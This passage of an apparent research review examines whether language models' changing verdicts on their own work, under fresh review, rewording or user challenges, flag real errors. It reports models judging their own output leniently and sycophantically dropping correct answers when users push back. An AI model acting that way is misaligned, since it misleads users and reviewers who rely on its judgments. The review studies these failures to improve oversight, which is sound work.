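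Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the error stayed in the model's own reply. So most of the failure came from the model not starting to check its work, and leaving the conversation is only one way to make it start. Models probably fail to start because of their training data. In several common datasets for fine-tuning chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that can introduce a correction, while text from reasoning models contains many. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots.

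Most models now write out some reasoning, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about them. But Claude Sonnet 4 still showed self-attribution bias when it reasoned. One possible explanation is that training models to correct themselves as they work doesn't make them stricter about work they have finished.

The figures are far smaller for mistakes that models made themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as external text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they already had the knowledge to catch at least that share. About nine in ten errors remained uncorrected, either because the model lacked the knowledge to correct them or because it still didn't check.

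### Does a fresh review find more errors?

A lower score helps only if it reflects real faults, so the more practical test is whether a model finds more of them when it reviews in a fresh context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 generate ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then planted five errors in each item, 150 in total. In one, a business-day calculator treated Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions.

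Song scored the reviews by precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The table gives the averages from the corrected version of the paper, in percent.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in each run |
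|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.7, 28.6, third run excluded |
| Fresh session, output and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

A fresh review scored higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). It did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and the fresh review's recall was slightly lower. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but its significance tests used only the first run.

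Even the clear result depends heavily on that first run. The fresh review was 18.5 points ahead of the second same-session review in the first run, 2.5 points ahead in the second run, and 0.2 points behind in the third. The significance test compares averages for the 30 items, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

Song also disclosed serious problems with the records. The coding tool that ran the reviews transcribed them into data files, and no raw model output survives. In the third run of the same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of problems appear word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be genuine model output. Song excluded that run and describes the others as unverified. Including the third run would have given the fresh review a significant advantage over the single same-session review as well (p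 = 0.043).

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) reports that a later audit also found that all 30 files in several runs share one timestamp, and that nobody recorded the prompts these sessions actually received. In the main script, the prompt for the second same-session review asks the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. A model that followed this instruction would skip errors it had already reported and look for less obvious ones, which could lower its score without any bias from the conversation.

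Language also complicates the comparison. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The automatic scoring looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low. But the model may also review better in English.

Claude added the planted errors in separate sessions, so they were not mistakes the model had made in the conversation under review. Since self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges what it has just generated, the experiment may understate the advantage of a fresh context. It can't show whether a model judges its work differently outside the conversation that produced it.

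Its most useful result for instability is how much the reviews overlapped in the errors they found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two fresh reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average, two same-session reviews by 61.8%, and one of each by 59.9%. Moving to a fresh context therefore changed the set of errors found no more than rerunning the review did, whereas a review by a different model overlapped less. If this holds more widely, much of the disagreement between an original review and a fresh one is ordinary variation between runs.

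### Removing the conversation and adding to it

The evidence suggests that removing the conversation that produced the work matters more than the passage of time. The best support comes from Khullar and colleagues, who kept the patch the same and changed where it appeared. The review experiment adds little. The fresh review that included the original request scored 3.3 points lower than a single same-session review, when it should have scored higher if a new session were enough by itself. That difference could be noise, or the request may have drawn the model's attention away from other faults.

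One disadvantage of judging work later in the same conversation is that the context keeps growing. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), also by Song, one fresh review had an F1 of 0.376, while versions with several rounds of review scored between 0.263 and 0.303. The extra rounds found a few more errors but produced many more false alarms. The true gap may be smaller, because 0.376 is close to the unusually good first run of the earlier experiment, which later runs didn't match.

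Recognising a mistake doesn't always remove its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models an incorrect draft and examined only the cases in which they correctly identified it as wrong. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the draft generally still affected the structure of the new attempt. A fresh context removes the request, the discussion and any reasoning that led to the output, but the judge must still read the output itself, and if it tries to solve the problem again, it may take the same wrong approach.

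Song argues that the poor result of the second same-session review also counts against elapsed time as an explanation. But that review immediately followed the first, so it tested repetition, not elapsed time. A test of elapsed time would have one fixed model version rate each patch in both the original conversation and a fresh context, immediately and again several weeks later. Because the interface is stateless, a program could send the same conversation on both dates. Repeated runs at each date would show whether any difference exceeded the noise floor.

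Waiting three weeks to ask the model in a fresh context would probably reveal little beyond the small effects of server conditions, because the model would get the same input as it would today. A team that wants a judgment made outside the original conversation can therefore ask for one as soon as the patch is finished.

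## What does a changed verdict show when the question is reworded or challenged?

A model can change its verdict on its own work when the question is reworded or when a user challenges the verdict. Only a challenge suggests that the verdict was wrong, so a model that changes its verdict after one may do so out of deference to the user as well as doubt about the work.

### What rewording changes

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge 880 items from existing datasets, none of them the judges' own work. The judges decided whether a statement was accurate, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, chose the passage that better answered a query, or chose the better of two responses. The rewordings were mild. In one pair of prompts, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate", with the same yes-or-no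 options.

Each judge assessed each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. If $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the share that get the same verdict when the identical prompt runs twice, the effect of the wording is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}}.$$

With two possible verdicts, this estimates the average of $-(p_1-p_2)^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of a "yes" under the two wordings. Yorke's correction for rerun noise gives the same quantity without the minus sign.

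Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for the choice of response and 3.4 for the choice of passage. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. Much of the coherence loss came from the rating scale. The loss shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3). The yes-or-no question about accuracy is the closest match to a pass-or-fail verdict on a patch, so about six points is a reasonable first guess for how much mild rewording would reduce agreement on patch verdicts.

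A judge whose ratings vary when the same prompt is repeated can look less sensitive to wording than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a difference of 20.6 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues then ran the same test through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent, which sent the items in batches and did not let them set the temperature. Agreement fell to 68.4% for repeated prompts and 56.0% for reworded ones, which reduced the measured effect of wording to 12.4 points.

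The formula helps explain this. Suppose a new wording lowers the probability of a "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48. At temperature 0 the software picks the likelier answer, so the verdict flips every time. At temperature 1 the same shift adds only $0.04^2$, or 0.16 percentage points, of disagreement. The researchers therefore excluded from their averages any judge that agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats in a given task.

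Rewording a question can also easily change its meaning by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark, partly because one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, which made a consistent judge seem to contradict itself. Asking whether a patch contains a bug instead of whether it is correct carries the same risk, because "no" then means the patch passes. The rebuilt benchmark never reverses the question, so its figures don't show how much reversal affects verdicts. An automated check confirmed that paired prompts used the same labels in the same direction, but no person or model independently checked all forty pairs to confirm that both prompts ask for the same judgment.

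### Rewording a request for confidence

Rewording a request for a confidence score can also change the scale, so these requests need particular care. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had 11 models answer factual questions and then state their confidence in their answers. They varied the instruction to answer the question in one test and the request for confidence in another. The confidence requests asked for a "probability", "certainty" or "confidence", for a number on different scales, or for a phrase such as "highly likely".

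Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.986 when the researchers changed the answer instruction and 0.913 when they changed the confidence request. The average standard deviations were therefore 0.014 and 0.087, so confidence varied about six times as much when they reworded the confidence request.

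The comparison is a little unfair to the confidence requests. In the first test, the researchers kept only the prompts that led to equivalent answers, and the confidence request that followed was nearly identical each time. In the second, they had to convert phrases into numbers and counted the strongest phrase, "almost certain", as 0.95, so a model that was completely confident under every prompt would still have shown some variation.

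Some individual cases were also far from the average. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model answered a question about titanium under ten different answer instructions. Its answers were equivalent, but it stated a confidence of 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Stable confidence isn't necessarily a good sign either, because stated confidence hardly changed even when a model's answers differed in meaning.

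### Doubt and deference

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of how models respond to being challenged, which they called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered classification questions, and a simulated user then questioned each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The models were answering again instead of judging a finished output. But a model that switches answers has rejected its own first answer, so the switch is close to a self-judgment.

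Models changed 27.3% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?". The second challenge adds the user's opinion but no information about the question, and it roughly doubled the share of changed answers. When the challenge mentioned a teacher who had called the answer wrong, models changed 54.4%. This pattern is typical of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with a user's apparent view at the expense of accuracy. Researchers partly attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings that reward agreement.

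Some willingness to reconsider is sensible, because people are more likely to question an answer that looks wrong. If users challenged 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a challenge would triple the odds that the answer was wrong. But a program that sends "Are you sure?" after every verdict challenges right and wrong ones equally, so its challenge is no evidence that the verdict is wrong. The model can't tell from the conversation whether a challenge was automatic.

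Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, found that a model that holds firm under one challenge doesn't reliably hold firm under another, which suggests that challenges measure more than doubt. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, "You are wrong!". The table shows how many right answers each model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

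| Model | Right at first | Abandoned / corrected after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned / corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but abandoned 71% of them when told it was wrong. The two models started with almost the same accuracy on the same questions, so the difference must come largely from how each responds to a particular kind of user message. The study had no neutral follow-up that just asked for the answer again, so some of the smaller numbers may be noise.

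### Six levels of pressure

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, compares rewording and challenges on the same items. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged texts from six datasets, deciding whether chatbot replies were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a passage, and whether replies to political questions hedged or refused. Each question had a two-way version and a 1-to-5 rating version, which made 14 tasks. The nine models had written the political replies themselves, but nearly all of the text came from other sources.

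The researchers first tested changes that gave the judges no relevant new information. They repeated the prompt, added a string of 64 random characters that the judge was told to ignore, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these three tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The random string itself had little effect. Across the nine judges, the average rate was 4.9% for plain repeats and 6.8% with the string.

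They then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns at six levels of pressure. A change meant any flip on the two-way tasks and a move of at least two points on the rating tasks. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original after the first and tenth challenges.

| Level | What the user does | Two-way, 1st | Two-way, 10th | Rating, 1st | Rating, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
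| 1 | Asks whether the judge is sure | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| 2 | Disagrees and gives an argument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 3 | Attributes the argument to an expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| 4 | Claims that three reviewers disagree, with arguments | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| 5 | Rotates through levels 1 to 4 | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| 6 | Adapts each argument to the judge's replies | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

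The paper's headline figures are higher. Its range for scripted pressure, 25% to 71%, matches only the two-way tasks at level 4 after ten turns. In other tasks and at other levels, scripted pressure changed as few as 2.2% of verdicts. The headline range for level 6, in which another model writes the challenges, is 62% to 91%. In that range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, while the lower figures in the table appear to be averages over the three. For a team that asks "Are you sure?" once, the relevant figures are 14.0% and 0.5%.

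The 0.5% is surprisingly low, because plain repeats changed nearly 3% of ratings on average. Asking the judge whether it was sure therefore seems to have produced fewer changes than running the prompt again. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, because the paper gives two different descriptions of how it counted repeats. But the result fits the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model never changed an answer it could still see unless someone gave it advice. A mild challenge in the same conversation can apparently create instability, or hide instability that plain repeats would reveal.

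A model's resistance to pressure had little to do with how repeatable its verdicts were. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge under trivial changes, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed an average of 49% across the six levels of pressure. Grok 4.1 with reasoning was the least stable under trivial changes, at 9%, but the most resistant to pressure, at 19%. Different challenges also changed the verdicts on different items. The rank correlation between the items that changed at levels 1 and 4 was only 0.36, compared with 0.69 for levels 2 and 3, which use the same kind of argument.

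Most changes made the verdicts worse. On the five datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes at levels 1 to 5 moved away from the label, and 70% did at level 6. A statistically significant majority moved towards the label in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and level. The challenges from level 2 upwards argued for whichever verdict the judge had rejected, so a judge that began with the wrong verdict received arguments for the right one. These shares don't show whether a change is a useful warning, because a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones that could change.

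The scale also affected the direction of the changes. Two-way verdicts moved more often towards the stricter option, such as "unsafe", while ratings mostly became more lenient. The shift towards strictness was strong only for the political replies, where more than 85% of two-way changes went towards "hedged" or "refused", compared with between 49% and 62% towards the stricter option on the other datasets. A team that challenges its judge could therefore get more rejections or more approvals depending on the scale it chose.

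The absolute rates in *Jagged Judges* are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose borderline items for most of the datasets. When they drew a random sample from one safety dataset, the rates at levels 1 to 5 fell from 17.9–29.0% to 12.4–19.6%, while the rate at level 6 stayed at about 70%. Selection can't explain all of the instability, because the judges were least stable at telling human from AI writing, and for that dataset the researchers had only balanced the two classes. None of the tasks involved code review, so the rates for patches could be quite different.

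### Yielding and updating

A model that changes its mind isn't always being sycophantic. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. They measure the two on separate groups of questions:

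$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers that become wrong under pressure}}{\text{all answers that were right at first}},$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that become right with evidence}}{\text{all answers that were wrong at first}}.$$

The pressure message contains a suggestion of a specific wrong answer and a question about whether the model is sure. The evidence is a reference note, such as the opening of a relevant Wikipedia article. When challenged on their own answers, four small open-weight models updated on the evidence at similar rates, from 53.7% for Qwen3-8B to 64.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The rates at which they yielded to pressure differed much more, with 17.1% for Qwen3-8B and 73.6% for Llama 3.2 3B. All four models updated less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points, when a user presented the note's text as a personal opinion, so the apparent source matters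 even when the evidence is identical.

Training a model to do better at either resisting pressure or updating when it should often made it worse at the other. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, its yielding rate on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7. Training for both goals together helped but did not always remove the conflict. A model that rarely changes its verdict when challenged may therefore resist valid corrections as well as misleading challenges.

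One weakness in the measure of updating is that the notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed any note it was given would have scored well. But the distinction between updating and yielding still helps to interpret a challenge. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so a model that changes a right answer in response is clearly yielding. Changed verdicts in *Jagged Judges* are harder to classify, because the judge may have deferred to the user or found the user's argument convincing.

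### Which second questions are usable

The safest rewording keeps the question, labels, scale and pass standard the same and changes only incidental words. For the patch that scored 9 and then 4, the reworded prompt could say "assess" instead of "rate" but still ask for a score from 1 to 10 under the same rubric. Running each wording twice, in separate conversations with no earlier score, would help show where a difference comes from. Two 9s under one wording and two 4s under the other would point to the wording, while a 9 and a 4 under one and an 8 and a 5 under the other would look like noise.

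Reversing the question or listing "fail" before "pass" can also be useful, provided the program translates the answers correctly. But a flip may only reflect the model's tendency to answer yes or pick the first option, so a team should first check how often each change causes flips on patches it knows are good.

Scores are hard to compare when the rewording changes the scale, the word for confidence or the standard, for example by asking whether the patch is ready to merge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a different problem when they added criticism or approval to the prompts of open-weight models. These cues raised the models' stated confidence but didn't bring it closer to the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

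If a prompt reveals the first verdict, hints that it was wrong or says that an expert disagrees with it, the model's second verdict isn't independent of the first. New evidence, such as a failed test, is a good reason for a model to change its verdict, but the two verdicts then rest on different information, so the change doesn't measure instability.

A team that still wants to use challenges can test for deference by showing the model the same patch in two new conversations. The user says they believe the patch works in one and that it is broken in the other. If the verdict agrees with the user both times, the model is probably responding to the user's opinion more than to the code.

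## Do changed judgments mark wrong outputs?

The most direct evidence that changes mark errors comes from models that answered the same questions twice. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that the answers the models changed had originally been wrong 1.6 to 5.4 times as often as their answers in general. A changed verdict on a finished patch may not be as good a warning. Even if it is, the second verdict alone may be a better warning than the change.

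### When a change is informative

Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the chance that the judgment changes on a wrong output, and $b$ the chance that it changes on a right one. The lift is then

$$\frac{a}{ea + (1-e)b}.$$

It can never exceed $1/e$.

Suppose, in an invented set of 1,000 outputs, that 150 are wrong and the model again changes its verdict on 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. This flags 145 outputs, of which 60 (41%) are wrong, so the lift is 2.8. A team that read only the flagged outputs would miss the other 90 wrong ones, or 60% of the errors. The error rate among the 855 unflagged outputs would be 10.5%, not much better than the 15% in the full set.

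The ratio $a/b$, which is 4 here, is easier to apply across settings than the lift, because a changed judgment multiplies the odds of an error by this ratio whatever the error rate. Suppose a better model gets only 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong, and its judgments change at the same two rates. The lift rises to 3.8, but reviewers can find the work more tedious because 98 of the 106 flagged outputs are fine.

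Noise lowers the lift because it changes verdicts on good and bad outputs alike. The amount of noise depends partly on how much freedom the judge has. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) examined 378 player actions from a scripted wargame. For each action, a judge set a target number, and a stored die roll decided whether the action succeeded. When the judge could only adjust a target that came from a rulebook, a rerun changed 2.9% of outcomes for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judge set the target itself, the figures were 15.9% and 13.5%.

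If loose grading added 12 percentage points to both rates in the invented example, the verdict would change on 52% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the right ones. The team would have to read 265 outputs instead of 145, and only 29% of them would be wrong. The 120 additional outputs would include 18 errors and 102 false alarms.

### Changes for the worse can still be warnings

In *Jagged Judges*, most changes under pressure moved away from the correct label, but that doesn't necessarily mean a change signals that the first verdict was right.

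That conclusion ignores how often the first verdict is right anyway. With two possible verdicts, a change away from the truth means that the first verdict was right, and a change towards it means that the first verdict was wrong. The share of changes that are corrective, $c$, is therefore also the share of changed verdicts that began as errors. If $e_v$ is the share of all first verdicts that are wrong, the lift for wrong verdicts is

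$$\frac{c}{e_v}.$$

The lift can be above 1 even when most changes are harmful, as long as the share of changes that are corrective is higher than the judge's error rate.

In *Jagged Judges*, $c$ was between 37% and 44% under scripted pressure and 30% under adaptive pressure. For a judge that is wrong 20% of the time, the lift would be about 1.9 to 2.2 under scripted pressure and 1.5 under adaptive. For a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, changed judgments would be about as likely to have been wrong as judgments overall under scripted pressure, and slightly less likely under adaptive.

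Which of these applies depends on how accurate the judges were before anyone challenged them. The paper's only figure for this, 60%, comes from an invented example with five items. The researchers also chose mostly borderline texts, on which an error rate near 40% is quite possible. The percentages also combine two-way verdicts with 1-to-5 ratings, for which the formula is only approximate. The data therefore don't show whether a changed judgment is a useful warning of an error or no warning at all.

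The challenge experiment by Saadat and Nemzer does include the starting accuracy. A changed answer after "Are you sure?" can apparently be a strong sign of error in one model and a misleading one in another. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 15.5% of the questions at first. After the challenge, nine of its answers switched between right and wrong, and seven of those had started wrong, a lift of 5. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 33.5% at first, but only six of its 78 switches had started wrong, a lift of 0.23. Both lifts would be higher if they counted changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-5.2 dropped 54% of its right answers, so its changes would mark errors only if it also changed more than 54% of its wrong ones.

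When a judge is simply asked again and the two runs are independent, its verdict is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Half of all changed verdicts were therefore wrong at first, however accurate the judge is. The lift is $1/(2e_v)$, or 3.3 for a judge that is wrong 15% of the time. After a challenge, 30% to 44% of changed verdicts were wrong at first, so by this measure a change after a challenge is a weaker sign of an initial mistake than a change after a plain rerun.

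All of this concerns wrong verdicts, but reviewers are looking for wrong outputs. Suppose a judge always failed broken patches and changed its verdict on a rerun only for working ones. Half of the changes would start from a wrong verdict, but a reviewer who read all the patches involved would find no bugs. Finding out whether verdicts change more often on broken patches requires data on both broken and working ones.

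### Answers that changed when the options moved

The problem disappears when the answer itself changes, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, because a wrong first answer is then a wrong output. Their pool of 32 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In two of the three tasks, MNLI-m and SNLI, the model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, αNLI, it chose which of two hypotheses better explained a pair of observations. An answer counted as right if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

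About 30 of the models then answered roughly 500 questions per task a second time, with the options in a different order. The table combines the published lifts and counts of changed answers. The αNLI row assumes that the error rate was close to the models' average on a larger sample.

| Task | Answers wrong at first | Changed answers that were wrong at first | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
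| MNLI-m | 33% | 54% | 1.62 | 3.0 |
| SNLI | 18% | 51% | 2.81 | 5.5 |
| αNLI | about 9% | about 50% | 5.36 | about 11 |

The lift more than triples from the first row to the last, but the chance that a changed answer was wrong stays at about one half. Two independent runs would produce this pattern, and they would also produce about as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On MNLI-m, the models changed 701 right answers to wrong ones and about 699 wrong answers to right ones. On SNLI, the figures were 549 and about 525. Accuracy therefore barely changed, even though a changed answer was far more likely to be wrong than an unchanged one.

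Wrong answers were about 2.3 times as likely to change as right ones on MNLI-m, 4.7 times on SNLI and roughly ten times on αNLI. This difference can arise without the models detecting any errors on the second attempt. Their answers changed on questions where they were close to guessing, and they were wrong on about half of those questions.

Flagging changed answers would still miss most of the errors, because most wrong answers did not change in the new order. Changed answers made up at most about a sixth of the wrong answers on MNLI-m and a fifth on SNLI, each of which had some 15,000 pairs of model and question.

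Many of the errors were also mild. When a model abandoned a right answer in the first two tasks, it switched to the option with the next most human support more than 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the other two. People disagree on these questions, and a "wrong" answer is often the second most popular reading. A patch that fails its tests is more clearly wrong, and models may change their judgments about it either less or more often.

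The study has two further limits as evidence about self-judgment. Li and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new order from ordinary variation between calls, though this matters little for a team that just wants a warning. More seriously, the models never assessed their first answers. They answered again without seeing them, which is closer to sampling several answers than to reviewing finished work.

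### Predicting more changes is not predicting errors

Some results show what predicts further instability, not what predicts errors. *Jagged Judges* compares three inexpensive ways to predict which texts a judge will change its mind about under pressure. The best predictor was agreement among the nine judges before any challenge, which had an average absolute rank correlation of 0.59 with the share of changed verdicts. The correlation was 0.42 for a judge's agreement with itself on identical reruns, and 0.37 for the stability of its verdict when two opposing arguments swapped places.

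A judge whose verdict changes on a rerun is therefore somewhat more likely to change it when someone argues against it. Reruns can help find fragile verdicts with little effort, but none of the three correlations involves the correct labels. The comparison also slightly favours agreement among models, because the same nine judges supplied both the initial verdicts and the changes.

Data in the appendix suggest that instability partly reflects ambiguity. When told that three reviewers disagreed, the judges changed 37.0% of their two-way verdicts on texts where human annotators had split two to one about safety, and 26.6% on texts where the annotators had been unanimous. The gap was similar for ratings. An ambiguous text may have no error for a reviewer to find. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the verdicts changed even where all three annotators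 had agreed.

The wargame experiment contains what looks like a clear negative result. Epstein also gave the 378 actions to a panel of four models, took the median of their estimates as the ruling, and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest estimates. Outcomes were not more likely to change when the spread was wide, although a wide spread had been predicted to mark hard cases.

| Spread among the four models | Actions | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's |
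|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 44 | 9.1% |
| Medium | 248 | 10.9% |
| Wide | 86 | 10.5% |

The correlation between spread and a changed outcome was 0.02, but "changed" here means that the panel and the rulebook gave different outcomes for the same die roll. Epstein did not rerun the panel, so the result doesn't show whether the panel would have changed its own rulings later. The spread also measures disagreement between different models, while instability is disagreement within one model. No action had a correct outcome, so there were no errors to predict.

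The die roll also often hides differences between the targets. If the panel's target and the rulebook's target differ by two, the outcome differs on only two of the twenty possible rolls. So even a spread that perfectly predicted the gap between the two targets would have correlated weakly with changed outcomes. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a wide spread means a fragile ruling, but it is little evidence that unstable self-judgments fail to mark errors.

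### Which of the two verdicts was right?

Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that it is hard for a program to settle the disagreements itself by keeping the changes that fix a mistake and rejecting those that introduce one. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. Telling harmful revisions from helpful ones therefore requires telling which original answers were right, and a model that could do that reliably would not have needed the second opinion.

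In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse answer when shown that three peers had all chosen it. To block this switch, a filter would need information about which way heat flows.

The argument is close to a tautology, as Hu acknowledges, and its strength depends on how well a model's own signals separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For six families of mostly small open-weight models, the best such signal reached an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, with an average of about 0.72. The signals included stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations. A confidence rule that blocked about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than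 chance.

Hu altered the activations of some models along a direction associated with being right. This changed how often they revised, but at moderate strengths the rates of harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell almost together. The AUROCs are lower bounds, since a better way to read the activations might exist. Much stronger models may also be better at judging their own work.

The argument is less damaging for human review than it first appears. It limits what a program can do with a flip when the program has only the model's own signals, but flips can still be more common among wrong outputs. The changed answers in the study by Li and colleagues show both, since they contained far more errors than average but about half had been right to begin with. A person who reads the code, or a test that runs it, adds information that neither verdict contained.

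### What one judgment can do alone

A second judgment takes time and money, so it is worth making only if it reveals errors that a cheaper signal would miss. The cheapest signal is the confidence a model states with its first judgment.

In one large test, models' stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong judgments, so the bar for changed judgments to beat looks very low. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 models solve each problem twice, pick the better of their own two solutions and state their confidence in the pick. A pick counted as right if it matched the majority vote of three judge models. Across 17,420 picks, average confidence was only 0.005 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the pick was right. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher when the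 pick was wrong. When all three judges agreed, picks made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were still wrong 38% of the time.

However, these models had little basis for confidence. Eleven of the 13 had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those eleven picked the preferred solution between 50% and 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both solutions could also be right, or both wrong, and then the preference was a matter of taste. A gap of 0.005 is a low baseline for a second judgment to beat.

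More capable models don't necessarily state more useful confidence. Members of the wargame panel, which included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could signal that they were unsure by reporting a confidence below 0.4. Epstein found that none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence was 0.56. But where a team can read token probabilities, the AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89 that Hu measured are a better baseline for disagreement than the near-zero gap.

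A harder test is whether disagreement between the two judgments flags wrong outputs better than the second judgment alone. In the main text of their paper, Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 on SWE-bench patches for ratings in a fresh context, against about 0.9 for ratings inside the conversation. If a fresh rating already ranks the patches that well, the disagreement can add almost nothing. Few real review tasks will be that easy, but the problem doesn't require an AUROC that high.

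In one version of the earlier invented example of 1,000 outputs, every changed judgment goes from pass to fail, and some outputs fail both times.

| First verdict | Second verdict | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 60 | 85 | 41% |
| Fail | Fail | 45 | 17 | 73% |
| Pass | Pass | 45 | 748 | 6% |

The rates of change are the same as before, 40% and 10%. A team that reviews only the changes reads 145 outputs and finds 60 errors, so 41% of what it reads is wrong. A team that ignores the first verdict and reviews everything that failed the second time reads 207 outputs and finds 105 errors, or 51%. If this team has time for only 145 outputs, it can start with the 62 that failed twice and then review changed ones, and it will find about 79 errors.

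In this example, the first verdict is useful, but in the opposite way from the original proposal. Among outputs that failed the second time, those that had passed the first time are somewhat less likely to be wrong than those that failed both times, so a changed verdict is a reason to move an output down the review list.

The same holds for scores whenever the first score carries some information of its own. Suppose one patch scored 9 and then 4, and another scored 4 both times. Ranking by the gap between the two scores puts the first patch far ahead of the second for review. Ranking by the fresh score treats them as equally suspect, and ranking by the average puts the second patch ahead.

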